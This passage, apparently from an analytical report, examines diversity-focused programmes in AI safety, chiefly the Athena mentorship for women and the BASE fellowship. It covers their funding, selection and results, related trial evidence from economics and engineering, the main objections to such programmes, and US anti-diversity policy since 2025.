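Short replied that the results would show whether Athena worked. The programme is based mainly on her interviews, which can't show that a retreat and two months of mentoring solve the problems women described.

Athena's first round had 13 fellows and 12 mentors. It received $20,000 through the funding site Manifund, or about $1,500 per fellow, according to Short's account there. Some participants went on to MATS and similar programmes, though Athena's funding appeal doesn't give the number. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked how many would have got in anyway. Short had not asked fellows that directly, but had asked whether they expected Athena to offer advantages they could not find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said "to some extent", and one thought other fellowships were good too. Those answers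 measure satisfaction more than effect, because fellows can only guess how they would have fared without the programme.

Manifund reopened Athena's appeal for a second round at the request of Ryan Kidd of MATS, and it raised another $8,000. A later listing, *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, advertised ten weeks of remote mentoring and a retreat, with applications due in August 2025. Athena does not appear to have published results for any round after the first, and it is unclear whether the autumn 2025 round took place.

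### Black in AI Safety and Ethics

Lawrence Wagner, a former research manager at MATS, started BASE in late 2025 with two colleagues. Its fellowship offers training and a mentored project in alignment, governance or security. Wagner reported 1,127 applications for the first cohort, from which BASE chose 345 finalists. Fifteen mentors had signed up. BASE later told donors that its technical director had trained 20 fellows from this cohort. If those 20 were the whole cohort, fewer than 2% of applicants got a place, while MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants in the same year.

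BASE asked donors for $350,950, including a $4,800 stipend for each of 30 fellows, and said that a reduced version with 10 to 15 fellows would need at least $260,000. It received $11,025, of which $10,000 came from Kidd, one of its advisers. Wagner spent $9,000 on his own living costs and the rest on software. BASE evidently still took more fellows than the reduced plan called for, so most fellows and staff probably worked unpaid. That makes the fellowship much less useful to people who cannot afford to work for free, although it is part-time and remote.

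The second cohort runs for 13 weeks from September to December 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026). Applicants take a coding or work test, then mentors choose among those who pass.

BASE also teaches the ARENA technical curriculum at a slower pace for people with jobs. The course began in January 2026 with 40 people from BASE's online community. BASE Research's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, a later appeal, says the technical director had trained eight members of that community. If those eight are the ones who finished, four in five dropped out, but the appeal does not explain why the numbers differ. It names dropout as a key risk and seeks $50,000, including $11,000 for computing power, to train 40 more people. By late 2026 donors had given about $14,450.

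BASE aimed for at least 80% of its fellows to finish the fellowship, 70% to complete a project and publish something, and 60% to move on to a job, internship or another fellowship. It does not seem to have published results against these targets. One visible product of the fellowship is *Whose Safety?*, the study of race in safety papers. Its first author did most of the work as a BASE fellow.

### Hackathons, networks and travel money

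Hackathons reach the most people. Apart Research's Women in AI Safety Hackathon, held over an International Women's Day weekend, drew more than 350 participants worldwide, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*. Teams at the Paris site made five submissions on subjects such as disinformation and safeguards for medical chatbots. Women in Tech Dubai's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* advertised $400 in computing credits for each participant and $1,800 in prizes, with no prior AI experience required.

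Apart and regional groups ran a similar event for the Global South. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 33 people came to the Bogotá hub on the first day and 25 submitted a report that weekend. The hub reached newcomers, as only two of the 13 people who answered a survey beforehand had ever published work on AI safety. AI Safety México ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, along with remote teams. *Running two AI safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports that one Mexican project got into Apart's longer fellowship and four entries ranked in the top half worldwide. It is hard to judge from that ranking how well the teams did without knowing how many Mexican entries there were.

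Other programmes have offered mentors or contacts. The *Epoch and FRI mentorship program summer 2023*, run by the research group Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute, was open to women, non-binary people and trans people of all genders. Mentees worked on AI forecasting under six mentors. In June 2026 four researchers launched WAIHSS, a network for women who study AI in the humanities and social sciences. Its focus is closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

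Travel grants are more established in mainstream machine learning than in AI safety. Women in Machine Learning, founded in 2006, and Black in AI, founded in 2017, have both paid for people to attend workshops at large conferences. AI safety has smaller versions, such as Athena's travel aid and a BASE appeal, linked to an effective altruism conference in New York, that raised $1,720. Travel grants do not help people who cannot get visas, which is one argument for regional programmes such as the Cape Town fellowship. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the fellowship's mentors came from institutions including Google DeepMind and MIT, so fellows still had access to senior researchers abroad.

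### What controlled trials in other fields found

None of these AI safety programmes has a comparison group, and few have followed participants for more than a few months. Researchers in other fields have run controlled trials, but none tested a programme quite like these.

The closest evidence comes from economics. Since 2004 the American Economic Association has run a mentoring workshop of about two days for female assistant professors. More women applied than it could take, so the organisers chose participants by lottery and followed the rest as a control group. Blau, Currie and colleagues reported in 2010 that, after five years, the early participants had on average three more publications and 0.4 more major grants than the control group, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. In a 2020 follow-up, participants were more likely than the control group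 to have tenure at a leading university. These are large effects for a short workshop, but the women already had doctorates and academic posts, unlike a student choosing between AI safety and an ordinary technology job.

Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017) studied an earlier stage, randomly assigning 150 women starting engineering degrees to a female mentor, a male mentor or no mentor. At the end of the first year, all the women with female mentors were still studying engineering, compared with 82% of those with male mentors and 89% of those with none. With about 50 women in each group, the gap between female mentors and no mentors was only five or six students. Still, if the result holds in AI safety, it is a problem that most of the field's mentors are men.

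Evidence on anonymous review is mixed. At a 2017 computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin showed the authors' names to some reviewers of each paper and hid them from others. Seeing the names multiplied the odds that a reviewer recommended acceptance by 1.63 for papers by famous authors and by 1.58 for papers from top universities, but had no clear effect for papers by women. Anonymous review might therefore help people without well-known referees or universities more than it helps women.

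Hiding applicants' identities can also backfire. In a French experiment on anonymous CVs, the gap in interview rates between minority applicants and others grew by about ten percentage points when employers could not see names and addresses. The firms had volunteered, and many may have been making allowances for minority applicants, which anonymous CVs prevented.

BASE could choose fellows by lottery, as the economists did, because it has many more qualified applicants than places. But a trial with one cohort of 20 fellows and 325 other finalists could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 30 percentage points in the share who go on to a job or another fellowship. Pooling five such cohorts would lower that to about 15 points.

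### What the programmes are for, and the objections

Some supporters of these programmes think it unfair that women and Black researchers have a harder time entering the field, whatever the effect on the research. Others mainly want more researchers. One reader told Short that "we need everyone we can get" was a simpler and less contentious case for Athena than the benefits of diverse teams. BASE similarly argues that its applicants would otherwise probably work on making AI more capable.

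BASE also claims that safety teams with similar backgrounds are likely to make the same mistakes about which threats matter, and that researchers from outside those circles would make different ones. There is little evidence that background changes people's judgement of AI risk, so this is a weaker reason than the need for staff. Its fourth argument, about legitimacy, is that a global treaty on AI would need support from Africa and Latin America, and that Black experts would help to win it. But governments negotiate treaties, and a fellowship open to members of the diaspora anywhere may train few people who advise African ministers.

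These aims can conflict. BASE told donors that this appeal would pay for work on existential risk and that it would raise money for ethics work separately. But the paper by its fellow argues that the field's focus on such risks leaves out harm to Black people. Funders who want more alignment researchers would judge that paper very differently from funders who want to change the field's priorities.

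One objection is that separate programmes stigmatise the people they are meant to help. In experiments by Heilman, Block and Lucas (1992), people rated a woman as less competent when they believed she had been hired under affirmative action. A mentor reading an application might similarly discount a place at Athena. But both Athena and BASE select on ability, and BASE's first cohort was harder to get into than MATS, if BASE's figures are right. Nobody has tested whether AI safety employers know this or take it into account.

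Another objection is that such programmes take money and mentors' time away from the main work. The concern about money is weak, because Athena and BASE together have raised about $55,000 on Manifund, less than three fellows cost in Cape Town. Mentors' time is a more serious concern, because the field has so few senior researchers. But BASE had more than 50 mentor applications before its first cohort, so it may be drawing on people whom the larger fellowships don't use. If so, it adds supervision to the field, though perhaps from less experienced supervisors.

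### American policy since 2025

President Trump ordered federal agencies to close their diversity programmes when he took office in January 2025. A second order requires organisations with federal contracts or grants to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. That spring the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many for work on widening participation in science. Courts later restored some of them.

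The direct effect on AI safety programmes seems to have been small, mainly because they had no federal funding. Athena and BASE have relied on private donations, and Athena held its retreat in Oxford. The indirect effects may matter more, because safety fellowships later recruit from the women and minority students whom university schemes help into computer science, and those schemes depended on federal grants. In *New initiative supporting women conducting research on AI* (2026), WAIHSS's founders list "sweeping cuts to education and scholarship funding" among their concerns, without blaming any particular government.

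BASE faces more legal risk than Athena. It hopes that government contracts will one day support its research group, and a contractor would have to sign the certification. Relying on private money wouldn't remove the risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Fearless Fund, an Atlanta investment firm, had probably broken a civil rights law of 1866 by offering grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The fund ended the grants as part of a settlement. An American fellowship that pays stipends only to Black applicants could face a similar lawsuit. Opening it to everyone while recruiting mainly through Black networks would lower that risk, but would probably leave fewer places for Black applicants.
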